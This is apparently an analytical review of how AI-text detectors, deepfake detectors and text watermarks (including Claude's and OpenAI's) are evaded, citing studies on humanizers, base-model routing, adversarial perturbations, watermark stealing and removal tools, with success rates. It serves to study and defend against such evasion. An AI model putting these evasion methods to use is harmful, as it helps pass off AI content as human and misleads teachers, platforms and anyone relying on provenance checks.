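*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran 2,568 texts through one commercial humanizer. Pangram's average score for the recent texts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, on a scale where 1 means AI. The rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so the two detectors no longer agreed much on which texts looked more AI-written. The humanized texts were longer, with shorter words and a less varied vocabulary. Training the humanizer against a detector could produce that pattern, but so could instructing it to write simply, and the study does not establish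 which method the company used.

An evader may not need a specialised tool either. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) gave Google's Gemini a writing sample from one of 55 named authors and asked it to rewrite AI-generated answers in that author's style. The median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0% across 991 answers, although Gemini received no feedback from the detector. The study had no ordinary rewrites for comparison, so it can't show whether imitating an author helped. The researchers also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the original answers.

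### Text from base models

One blind attack uses a base model, which has learned to predict human text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Detectors mostly pick up habits from that later training. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors tend to mistake base models' text for human writing. GPTZero and Pangram both provided research credits for the work.

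Nicks and colleagues' results include an earlier sign of this. They used a base Llama 2 model, and before any evasion training, GPTZero and Winston could barely tell its text from human writing, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53. The shortness of the passages may also have contributed.

Base models are poor at following instructions, so their text is usually of little use to someone with an assignment. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) got around this by having Claude Opus 5 direct an older base model and assemble answers mostly from its output. Pangram's detection rate fell from 77% for Claude's own answers to 24% for the assembled ones, which generally kept more than 90% of the quality of Claude's own work. The method required no training and no access to a detector. It can cost up to 30 times as much per answer, which would deter a spammer but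 perhaps not a student with a flat-rate subscription.

This weakness depends on AI companies releasing base models, which leading developers now do less often, and not on the release of a detector. Masrour and colleagues explain that they deliberately left base-model text out of Pangram's training data because few people used base models and their writing was worse. Dhingra and Pruthi report that Pangram still treats such text as outside its detector's scope, and they urge detector companies to start training on it. It's uncertain whether that would work, because base-model text may be too similar to human writing.

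### Transfer, cost and retraining

Attacks on a public detector can be expected to work on private detectors that use similar networks, but not on detectors in general. When Wang and colleagues trained a second rewriter on RADAR's scores and on different texts, 95% of its output passed RADAR but only 19% passed the MAGE detector. On the same test collection, 65% of the output from the rewriter trained on MAGE passed RADAR and 86% passed MAGE. An owner who publishes one detector and keeps a closely related one private should expect attacks to work on both, though the risk is lower if the private detector works differently.

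These attacks cost between $10 and a few hundred dollars for anyone with the skills to carry them out, and sharing them removes the need for those skills. Meng and colleagues published four finished evaders aimed at commercial detectors, and Wang and colleagues put a public demonstration of their rewriter online. This closely follows Leibowicz and colleagues' story of Roberta, Paul and Bob, though none of these studies measured whether more students or spammers evaded detection as a result.

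The theory also predicts that evaders will use the crudest method that works. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry to a contest to evade unseen detectors. The team trained a model against a stand-in detector from the contest's previous round and found that high evasion rates could come from simpler language rather than a more elaborate imitation of human style. The commercial humanizer that defeated Pangram simplified its texts similarly.

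Retraining a detector works well against a known attack but less well against a new one. Meng and colleagues retrained a detector on 200 texts from one of their evaders, which cut that evader's success rate to 11%. A second evader, built the same way from a different random start, still succeeded 71% of the time. Paraphrasing every text before the detector saw it worked better, because this removed many of the evader's small edits. It kept the evader's success rate below 10% on most datasets, but it also made the detector flag more human writing. On one set of questions and answers, the false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 10%.

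Pangram faced a similar tradeoff. Before the company trained its detector on humanized text, the detector caught 73% of such text and wrongly flagged 0.27% of human essays. Afterwards, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. For every 10,000 human essays, that is an increase from 27 false flags to 340. When the company added the output of the worst humanizers to the training data, the detector wrongly flagged 6% of human essays.

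## The record of deepfake detection

Laboratory attacks on text detectors show what evaders could do, but not whether real evaders adapt after a detection method is disclosed. One case from deepfake detection seems to show that they do. In June 2018 a team published a way to spot fake videos, and within a year the fakes had changed.

### Faces that didn't blink

Siwei Lyu, the forensics researcher who kept a later technique secret, became interested in deepfakes in January 2018. According to Naked Security's *DARPA takes aim at deepfake forgeries*, his team made about 50 fake videos and tried existing forensic methods on them, with mixed results. In the UAlbany News Podcast's *Detecting Deepfake Videos with Siwei Lyu*, he recalls that the videos had seemed eerie for some time before he realised the faces never blinked. Fakes the team had found online had the same flaw.

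The flaw came from the generators' training data. Generators learned a person's face from photos collected online, and because people rarely publish photos of anyone with their eyes shut, the generators had trouble drawing closed eyes. Lyu writes in *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye* that healthy adults blink every 2 to 10 seconds. His team trained a neural network to judge whether the eyes in each frame were open or closed, then compared the blinking rate with the normal range. He reports a detection rate above 95% but no false positive rate. The method needed a reasonably long video, because a real person who blinks every ten seconds may not blink in a short clip.

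Li, Chang and Lyu submitted *In Ictu Oculi* (2018), which describes the blink-detection method, for online publication on 7 June. Less than two weeks later, University at Albany's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018) warned that forgers could produce realistic blinking with more training data, better models or later editing. In June 2019, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that "the latest generation of deepfakes has adapted". The method had therefore started to fail within about a year.

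### Whether the paper caused the change

In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) told a US House committee that forgers have the upper hand because they can adjust their generators whenever someone publishes a new detection method. He says in Verizon's *Media Forensics* that people "very quickly take note and develop counteracting methods", and the article reports that deepfakes began to blink more normally after his paper came out. A reader of the Naked Security article had already complained, "Way to tell the forgers where they have to improve their techniques!"

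Withholding the team's software would have made little difference, because a forger only needed to know that the faces didn't blink. Forgers could then easily fix the flaw by training their models on pictures of closed eyes or on video.

However, forgers had a reason to fix the flaw even if they had never heard of the paper. An unblinking face looks strange, which is how Lyu noticed the flaw. Someone who switched from photos to video to get more natural movement would have fixed the blinking too, perhaps without noticing. None of Lyu's accounts identifies a forger who changed a generator because of the paper.

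The timing alone can't show whether publication sped up the change. A better test would compare blinking with flaws that researchers knew about in 2018 but kept to themselves. If those disappeared just as quickly, publication made little difference. Without that comparison, we can conclude at most that the paper may have hastened a change that better training data would have brought anyway.

### Reflections and heartbeats

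Lyu's team later found another flaw, this time in still portraits. A person's eyes in a photograph should reflect roughly the same scene, but in AI-generated portraits they often reflected different ones. In Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*, Lyu explains that a forger can't fix this properly by copying the reflection from one eye to the other. The eyes see the scene from slightly different positions, he says, and his software can check for the difference. Newer generators, trained on much more data, largely removed the flaw, though Lyu could still see small discrepancies. His team had meanwhile found that the pupils in some generated faces weren't properly round.

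This resembles the blinking case, and the cause is again uncertain. Lyu thinks publication helps forgers improve, but he also says the reflections were wrong because the people who trained the first models hadn't chosen their data carefully enough.

Heartbeats provide clearer evidence. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of a person's skin, which a detector can measure in video. Lyu listed missing heartbeats as a sign of fakery in his 2019 testimony, so forgers had years to respond. But when a team including Peter Eisert of Humboldt University in Berlin tested its detector on recent deepfakes, it often found a realistic heartbeat that nobody had deliberately added. It came from the "driving" video, footage of a real person whose movements the fake copies. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that "a detector that worked nicely two years ago begins to completely fail today".

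Forgers defeated this method by accident while making better fakes. A detection method can therefore stop working after publication without publication being the cause, which is a good reason to be careful about blaming publication in the blinking case.

### Attacks with and without access

Laboratory attacks can separate the effect of access to a detector from that of better generators, because researchers can attack the same fakes in different ways. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) describes a hoax in which a 17-year-old American student invented a congressional candidate, gave him an AI-generated portrait and got Twitter to verify his account. A leading detector rated the portrait 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid made changes too small to see, it rated the portrait 99% real.

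Another research team had built this detector by training a neural network on images from one generator, ProGAN. The detector also recognised images from ten other generators, so a new generator doesn't always defeat an existing detector, at least if the new generator works similarly to the one used in training.

With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid used its gradient to alter each image, changing each colour value by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255. Half of the fakes passed as real after changes to 1% of their pixels. They also designed a small square of visible noise that worked on any fake. Someone with no technical knowledge could paste the square onto an image, but a platform that knew about it could look for it.

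Carlini and Farid then tried a blind attack. They trained their own detector on ProGAN images and altered fakes until it classified them as real. Their detector was much less accurate than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.96. The altered fakes still lowered the target's AUROC to 0.22, far worse than guessing.

Carlini and Farid carried out this blind attack without using the target detector, but they knew what kind of network it was and which generator's images it had been trained on. An attacker facing a detector with a secret design would have less information.

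*Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020), a UC San Diego study, compared attacks on video detectors by attackers with full access to the detector and by attackers who could see only its scores. The attacks targeted XceptionNet and MesoNet, which judge each frame separately, and a detector that judges seven frames together, with which the company NTech-Lab won third place in Facebook's deepfake detection contest. The table gives the results for altered videos after compression.

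| Detector | Measure | Full access | Score access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN-trained image detector | AUROC after the attack (about 0.96 before) | 0.0005 | Not tested | 0.22 |
| XceptionNet | Fake frames that passed | 98% | 84% | Not tested |
| MesoNet | Fake frames that passed | 99.5% | 78% | Not tested |
| NTech-Lab's detector | Fake seven-frame sequences that passed | 100% | 51% | Not tested |

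For the same detector, hiding the weights lowers the attack's success rate by 14, 21 or 49 percentage points, though this is still not enough to make any of the three detectors reliable. The protection looks much smaller in UC San Diego's press release, which gives success rates on compressed video of 85% with full access and 78% with scores. Those figures are for different detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet respectively, and the attack on XceptionNet was allowed to change the video less.

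Full access also let the attackers change the videos less. On XceptionNet, the largest change to any pixel averaged 1.3% of the brightness range with full access and 4.7% with only scores. Neither study shows how much a yes-or-no verdict would help an attacker.

### What the attacks cost

The score-access attack needed an average of 2,153 queries per frame. At that rate, a ten-second clip with 25 frames a second would take about 540,000 queries. If a service counted each frame as a check and allowed 20 checks a day per account, an evader with 1,000 accounts would need almost four weeks. A service that returned one score for a whole video would reveal even less. Query limits should therefore protect video detectors from this attack much better than they protect text detectors from a student with one essay.

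When Carlini and Farid had the detector's weights, their attack on images needed no queries and took under a tenth of a second per image. Access to weights therefore reduces the time and queries needed for evasion far more than the success rates alone indicate.

But many evaders need neither method. The student behind the fake candidate could have uploaded different portraits until the detector missed one. Carlini and Farid say this would take ten attempts on average if the detector caught 90% of fakes. Such a detector would still have made the hoax harder to carry out, which they consider worthwhile even if a committed forger can beat the detector.

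Access to a detector can also help someone discredit real evidence. Carlini and Farid made the detector label half of a set of genuine images as fake by changing just under 7% of their pixels. This was harder than passing off a fake as real, but the changes were still tiny. A politician's supporters could alter a genuine photograph of him in this way and then circulate the detector's result.

### Later attacks and defences

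*The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) reviews several attacks on deepfake detectors that build on Carlini and Farid's work, but notes that these attacks don't cover more modern detectors. The attacks' success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current detector would perform.

One later attack, StatAttack, makes a fake image's overall statistics more like those of real images. According to *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024), changes designed this way can transfer from one detector to another.

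The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter fakes to fool the current version of a detector and then train the next version on them. The 2024 paper says this has worked well against attacks on image and video systems in general, and Hussain and colleagues recommend it for deepfake detectors. Carlini and Farid were more doubtful, because adversarial training had given only limited protection to networks that recognise everyday objects, and they thought detecting fakes was harder.

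Carlini and Farid also found a possible reason why the detector was so easy to fool. Fooling it took changes about a tenth as large as those needed to fool an object-recognition network. On average, the changes lined up with the grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. The researchers suspected that the detector had partly learned a compression quirk in its training images, but they hadn't confirmed this. If they were right, cleaner training data might have made the detector harder to fool.

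### Facebook's contest

Lyu testified in 2019 that detectors had done well on researchers' test collections but that nobody had yet tested them on real-life deepfakes. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, provided a partial test. In Scientific American's *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*, Lyu reports a top score of 82.56% on the contest's evaluation data but 65.18% on unseen videos.

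If half the videos are fake, guessing is right 50% of the time. On a platform where fakes are rare, a detector with 65% accuracy would probably be wrong nearly every time it flagged a video.

Release can't explain the drop, because the test videos already existed when the detectors were tested on them, so nobody could have adapted those videos to the winning entries. The contest therefore supports the prediction that a detector can fail without being released, because real-world videos differ from the ones it was trained on.

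The result may even overstate how well detectors work. Lyu notes that the contest measured average performance on large numbers of automatically produced fakes. Someone trying to do serious harm may spend hours retouching a single video by hand, which can remove the traces a detector relies on.

Generators have also improved since then. Lyu (2026) reports that the realism of AI-generated faces, voices and full-body performances rose far more in 2025 than many experts had expected. In low-resolution video calls and on social media, these fakes can now reliably fool untrained people. Detectors may still catch them, since software can find traces that people can't see. But people can no longer rely on noticing that something looks wrong, which is how the unblinking faces were caught.

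### Compression and editing

Social media platforms compress videos on upload, and people crop, resize and re-share them, which can remove traces that detectors rely on. Carlini and Farid report that such ordinary processing often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. The ProGAN-trained detector's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to just above 0.94 when its test images were compressed and blurred, but AUROC can understate such losses.

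Compression can also spoil an attack. Carlini and Farid's first method made changes so slight that saving the image in an ordinary format erased them. With full access to the XceptionNet detector, Hussain and colleagues' basic attack got 99.9% of fake frames past it before compression but only 58% afterwards.

The researchers made their changes survive compression by testing them on blurred, noisy, shifted and resized copies of each frame. The success rate on compressed video rose to 98%, but the largest pixel change roughly tripled. In a separate test with very heavy compression, the method still succeeded on 80% of frames. Compressing uploads therefore makes evaders work harder and accept more distortion, but it doesn't stop them, and it may weaken the platform's own detector.

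### Telling the causes apart

A platform that catches fewer fakes than it did last year may be facing new generators, more editing or deliberate evasion. It could tell these causes apart by making some fakes itself and testing the same detector on each kind of file. The figures below are invented.

| Fakes tested | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Last year's generators, original files | 90% |
| This year's generators, original files | 70% |
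| This year's generators, after the platform's compression | 60% |
| Fakes that people posted this year | 45% |

Here new generators account for 20 points of the fall from 90% to 45%, and compression accounts for 10. Deliberate evasion may explain some of the remaining 15, but so may ordinary cropping, captions and filters. The detector's release therefore explains at most a third of the fall.

The platform would also have to find the posted fakes without using its detector, or it would count only the ones the detector caught. It could use fakes that journalists or victims identified, although these may be cruder than the ones nobody noticed.

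Slightly blurring uploads might help identify deliberate evasion. If a detector misses a fake in its original upload but flags it after blurring, someone may have added noise to fool the detector. This test would not catch attacks designed to survive processing, like the one by Hussain and colleagues.

### Detectors that became public

NTech-Lab published its trained deepfake detector, and Hussain and colleagues downloaded and attacked it. With full access to the model, they reduced its detection rate for fake sequences from 92% to zero, even after compression. The experiment shows that publication made the detector easy to beat, but the attackers were researchers looking for weaknesses, so it doesn't show that forgers took advantage of the release.

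A larger release could provide better evidence. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme called SemaFor that developed tools for detecting manipulated media. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* reports that about a year into the programme, its manager, Matt Turek, said it was working closely with the military, intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement. DARPA (2024) announced an open-source catalogue of the programme's resources in March 2024 and called on companies and academics to build on them.

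Researchers could compare detectors from the catalogue with similar private ones on fakes posted before and after that date. If the public detectors lost accuracy faster, and mainly on fakes with added noise, that would be good evidence that forgers had used those detectors.

A small difference might mean only that forgers had found easier methods. Someone who can post a different fake has little reason to download a detector and calculate its gradient. Timing also matters, as Carlini and Farid argue. A detector that misses a fake today may catch it after an update in six months, which helps a historian or a court but does little about a social media post that most people see within hours.

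### Changing the original

The record of detecting deepfakes by blinking and heartbeats fits the prediction that a detector will struggle when the thing being imitated stays the same, as human faces do. Researchers had to keep finding new differences between real and fake faces, and these became harder to see.

Lyu now recommends relying more on cryptographically signed media, along with forensic tools such as his lab's Deepfake-o-Meter. His recommendation fits the theory because signing changes the original, but it is a judgement about what to do next, not a test of signed cameras.

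Deepfake makers collect training data by running software that finds and crops faces in thousands of online photos and videos. Lyu's team also developed invisible noise that hides real faces from this software and makes it detect faces in patches of background or clothing instead. A website could add the noise to pictures when people upload them. A generator trained on the resulting collection would produce worse fakes that are easier to detect.

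A forger could get around the noise by marking the faces by hand. In his testimony, Lyu calculated that this would take 1,500 selections for one minute of video at 25 frames a second. That much work might deter a teenager making a video of a classmate, but probably not a government. The protection could also fail over time, since newer face-finding software might find faces despite the noise, and nobody can add new noise to photos that a forger has already downloaded.

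## The record of watermark removal

A deepfake detector can miss more fakes because generators have changed or because people are deliberately evading it, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Watermarks allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can put the same kind of mark into a thousand texts, attack each text with and without access to the detector, and compare the results.

### How a key steers word choice

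A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then uses random numbers to pick one. In "The weather today was cold and…", an example from Anthropic, either "overcast" or "grey" could come next. The text watermarks that companies now use don't change these probabilities, only the source of the random numbers. The software calculates the numbers from a secret key and the few preceding tokens, so anyone with the key can calculate them again later.

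One example is Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. For each candidate token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Probability p | Number r from the key | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
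| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

Here "grey" is chosen, although the model gave "overcast" a slightly higher probability. With a different key or different preceding words, r would change and "overcast" might be chosen. Over all possible keys, "overcast" is chosen exactly 60% of the time, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

The formula also explains why factual text carries so little of the watermark. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, an alternative with a probability of 1% has its r raised to the power of 100. Even an r of 0.95 then shrinks to 0.006, so the expected word is chosen almost regardless of the key.

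Another design, which Milis and colleagues call Maryland, uses the key to put a random quarter of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step. The generator then makes every green token about seven times as likely relative to the rest. Unlike Gumbel-max, this changes how often the model uses each word. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that, like Gumbel-max, changes only the randomness.

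### How the detector tests for the mark

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the test with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would have worked. In a watermarked version, seven of the eight words are ones the key favours. In ordinary text, about four would be favoured by chance.

Detectors need long passages because short ones can match by chance. Ordinary text would produce seven or more matches in eight words about 3.5% of the time, which is too often for eight words to prove anything. It would produce 70 or more matches in 80 words less than once in 100 billion times.

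A Gumbel-max detector recalculates r for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). The sum averages 1 per token in ordinary text and more in marked text, because tokens with a large r were chosen more often. An ordinary text of 360 tokens scores about 360 on average and exceeds roughly 420 only once in a thousand times, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would set its cut-off at roughly 420.

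The 80-word example also shows what an evader gains from access to the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags a text with 55 or more matches, so the evader has to get from 70 down to 54. An evader with no access replaces words at random. Some of the replaced words didn't match to begin with, and half of the new ones match by chance, so it takes about 43 replacements. An evader with token-level scores can replace only matching words and choose only substitutes that don't match, so 16 replacements are enough. With only a yes-or-no verdict, the evader doesn't know which words to change but can stop once the text is no longer flagged.

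Real edits do more damage than this because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous three, changing one token also scrambles the scores of the next three. When an evader changes a share ρ of the tokens at random, a token keeps its signal only if it and the three before it are unchanged, which has probability (1 − ρ)⁴. Changing 10% of the tokens leaves 66% of the signal, and changing 20% leaves 41%.

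### What access adds to removal

Milis and colleagues measured these differences with 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens. To remove the watermarks, they had an even smaller model rephrase the answers or a program replace up to 10% of the words. To forge watermarks, they tried to make human answers look watermarked. All the detectors had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on watermarks with a single key.

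| Attack | Watermark | No access | Verdict only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by replacing words | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
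| Forgery by rephrasing | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Adding verdicts to blind rephrasing only slightly increases the number of texts that get through, but it greatly reduces the number the provider can still catch, which is what the provider mainly cares about. Blind rephrasing leaves 29.6% of Gumbel-max texts detectable, and rephrasing with verdicts leaves 18.6%. The provider therefore loses more than a third of its remaining detections with Gumbel-max, and about 60% with the green list.

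Full access matters most to an evader who wants to change very little. Replacing words distorted the texts only about a third as much as rephrasing did, but it rarely removed the watermark unless the evader could see which words carried it. This supports the prediction that distortion limits evasion and access reduces the distortion needed. But the benefit varies greatly with the watermark's design. Full access raised the success rate of word replacement to 72% for Gumbel-max but only 16% for the green list.

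The blind attacks in this comparison were also fairly simple. When the team used a different open model, Gemma-3-4B, to rephrase texts watermarked with a two-key version of Gumbel-max, blind removal succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with about 82% for the usual rephrasing model. Gemma also changed the texts more, with a distortion of 0.079 instead of 0.052. Milis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained paraphrasing models to remove known kinds of watermark. These models evaded every watermark in the study with negligible loss of quality and without querying a detector. If such models become common, access to a public detector will do little to make removal easier.

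### Forging a mark and stealing its rules

A yes-or-no verdict hardly helps a forger because human text starts far below the cut-off. The detector keeps returning "no watermark" through many changes, and the forger needs a score to see whether the text is getting closer to the cut-off. The results match the expectation that a detector would affect forgery more than removal, provided it reveals more than a verdict.

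Attackers can forge a watermark without a detector by a method called watermark stealing. They collect many texts from the watermarked model and many ordinary ones, and compare how often each word follows the same preceding words in each collection. If "grey" follows "cold and" much more often in the watermarked texts, the key probably favours it there. With enough counts, attackers can write new text that uses the favoured words without learning the key.

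Milis and colleagues tested a stealing method that Jovanović, Staab and Vechev published in 2024. The method forged the mark on most texts when the watermark depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on the previous three. This is probably because a given run of three tokens appears much less often than a run of two, so the attacker has too few examples of each to get useful counts.

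A provider can therefore make its watermark harder to steal by basing it on more of the preceding tokens, but this makes removal easier. With a look-back of ten tokens, changing 10% of a text would leave only 31% of the signal instead of 66%. Anthropic has said that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before" but has not said how many.

A new key would also protect new text from a thief, as the egg studies suggest, but it would do nothing against rephrasing, which doesn't depend on the key.

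### Publishing one key and keeping the other

Milis and colleagues propose a split-key design in which anyone can test for the public key's half of the watermark. The provider tests for both halves together and then checks whether they are equally strong.

In this last check, the provider subtracts the private key's score from the public key's for each token. In a text that nobody has tampered with, the keys are interchangeable, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider adds up the differences, then recomputes the total 50,000 times, giving each difference a random sign. If fewer than one in a thousand of these random totals are as far from zero as the real one, somebody has probably used the public detector to guide their edits. A negative total suggests that they were trying to remove the watermark, while a positive total suggests forgery.

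In one test, the watermarked text was an answer about how Facebook guesses whom its users know. The attacker had full access to the public half and changed 5% of the words. The public detector's p-value rose from about one in 700,000 to 0.13, so the text appeared unwatermarked. The combined test still detected the watermark, with a p-value below one in 10,000. Even these few changes left traces in the prose, which now mentioned interactions "such as your comments, and events".

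The next table shows what happens as the attacker changes more words. The last column counts only texts that escaped both of the provider's tests.

| Words changed | Blind attack escapes the provider | Full-access attack passes the public detector | Full-access attack escapes the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 36.6% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 91.5% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 99.8% | 32.4% |
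| 20% | 26.9% | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Using the public detector's scores to guide edits helps an attacker up to a point, then backfires. An attacker who changes 40% of the words this way will almost certainly pass the public detector but fail the private check, because the edits remove one half of the watermark and leave some of the other. An attacker who ignored the detector and changed the same share of words at random would escape three times out of four.

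The design makes the public detector less reliable for honest users, because half a watermark is weaker evidence than a whole one. The public detector missed 9.0% of unaltered watermarked texts, while the provider's test missed 1.7%. The gap is wider for short passages. Given only the first 100 tokens, the provider's test caught 58% of texts and the public detector caught 25%, so a teacher using the public detector on a single paragraph would miss most AI text, even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

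Using two tests also increases the provider's false positives. If each test is set to wrongly flag one human text in a thousand, at least one of them would flag about two in a thousand.

### Attackers who allow for the second key

An attacker who knows about the private check can also try to satisfy it. Milis and colleagues tested attackers who pushed the public p-value past the cut-off by a chosen factor and then eased off, hoping to weaken both halves of the mark without leaving an obvious gap between them. With full access to the public half and a factor of 1,000, rephrasing escaped both private tests 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for blind rephrasing. Distortion was only slightly higher, at 0.057 versus 0.052.

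The provider caught 19.3% of texts rephrased without a detector and 1.3% of those rephrased with one. That difference is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that publishing half the key leaves watermark removal about as effective as it already is without a detector.

However, a blind attacker can also succeed more often by accepting slightly more distortion. When the rephrasing model chose its words more randomly, blind attacks escaped detection 93.3% of the time at a distortion of 0.060. The fairest estimate is therefore that, at equal distortion, full access adds more than 5 percentage points but probably well under 18. The conclusion still holds for how many texts get through, but it is weaker if the provider values the few texts it can still catch.

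The careful attacker gained less from replacing words. The best result was 30.7%, compared with about 25% for blind replacement, though the careful attack caused only half as much distortion. Attackers who went furthest past the public cut-off almost always failed, because they needed so many edits that the gap between the halves became obvious.

Careful attackers with full access to the public half forged watermarked text by replacing words in human-written text, and 44.7% of their forgeries passed both private tests. That rate is a serious problem for a company that wants to show it didn't produce a defamatory paragraph.

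These attacks all used token-level scores, but a public website would more likely return only a verdict. In the verdict-only tests, attackers were allowed to change up to 40% of the words. When they stopped as soon as the public detector cleared the text, 10.3% of texts escaped detection by the provider. When they made three times as many edits, 68.4% escaped. Attackers who saw no verdicts and changed the full 40% got 75.3% of texts past the provider, so verdicts mainly helped attackers limit distortion. Split keys therefore seem reasonable for offering public verdicts but poor for offering public scores.

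Independent tests would be useful, partly because three of the five researchers work at Meta and a fourth did the work during an internship there. The split builds on TextSeal, a two-key watermark that the three Meta employees helped to design, so a finding that two keys make public detection safe favours their own scheme. However, the researchers reported the attacks that most weaken their case, and they also tested the design on versions of the green list and SynthID-Text. They attacked only their own implementations, on small open models, so a commercial watermark on a much larger model might behave differently.

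The private check may also work less well in some languages. When attackers with full access to the public half replaced 20% of the words, 1.4% of English texts escaped both tests, compared with 64% of Hindi texts. The sample had only about 70 texts in each language, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The Hindi texts had a weaker watermark even before the attack.

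### The rush to clean Claude's text

In August 2026, people began building tools to remove Claude's text watermark, which hardly anyone could test for. Anthropic had announced that new Claude models would mark their text worldwide to comply with EU rules. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned on 12 August that press officers who used Claude only to tidy up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on the text.

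Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the best-known remover in about five hours. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that more than 4,500 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Within about a week the count had passed 14,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, and American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week. Another developer said his tool had gained 8,500 users in a day, but reporters couldn't confirm the figure.

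None of this shows that the tools worked. Many removed hidden characters and file metadata, but Claude's text watermark consists entirely of word choices, so removing it means rewriting the text. SC Media reported that Meyer admitted his tool couldn't yet do this. By the time The Next Web described it, the tool also rewrote the text, though it still came with no guarantee.

Some early users may have been trying to remove a watermark from text that had none. The Next Web reports that watermarking began on 2 August, but Anthropic wrote on 14 August that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark and that it was still working on adding it to existing ones.

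Milis and colleagues judged the rewriting step in Meyer's tool equivalent to their own rephrasing attack. That attack usually succeeded without a detector, so the tool's rewriting probably removes Claude's mark from many texts, although this is inferred from results on other watermarks and other models. Anthropic concedes that replacing every word removes the mark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated.

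An evader who rewrites text with a chatbot also risks swapping one company's watermark for another's, if the chatbot's provider marks its text. Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told reporters that providers of tools that regenerate text may be legally required to mark the result.

The watermark removers give little support to the theory that releasing a detector starts the race. Announcing a watermark was enough to create demand for a remover, which took only a working day to build. Keeping the detector private did not delay the tools' appearance, but it may well have delayed their improvement, because neither developers nor customers can tell a good remover from a useless one without a way to test it.

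Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University expects this to change once a detector is public, because people could then use it to build removal tools. At first, a public detector might only expose the removal tools that don't work. A student who trusts a tool that strips only metadata will hand in an essay with its watermark intact, but with a public detector she could find the watermark before her teacher does. Schools would then lose some deterrence, just as they do when students can check their paraphrases at home.

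Legal risk seems to have deterred few people so far. Kollnig told reporters that neither the EU's AI Act nor Anthropic's terms appear to forbid making or sharing removal tools. A user who presents Claude's work as human-written could still break Anthropic's usage policy, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* notes that dozens of similar tools already claimed to clean AI images and videos.

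### Detectors for Claude and ChatGPT since August

The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic planned to release a public detection service with its next model. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) found in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not test for the mark. In early December, Anthropic was still offering text detection only as a private preview, with plans to widen access over time. Apparently no one has published a test of the August removers against Anthropic's detector, although independent researchers can apply to use it.

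Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably mark their text when a developer changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A researcher testing a watermark remover on that text could easily credit the tool with removing a mark that was never there. Checking every text for the mark before the attack as well as after it would avoid this error.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. It is adding the mark to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can switch it on. As with Claude, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which reports only whether it finds a mark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI is keeping the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.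 OpenAI's stated reason does not include evasion. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

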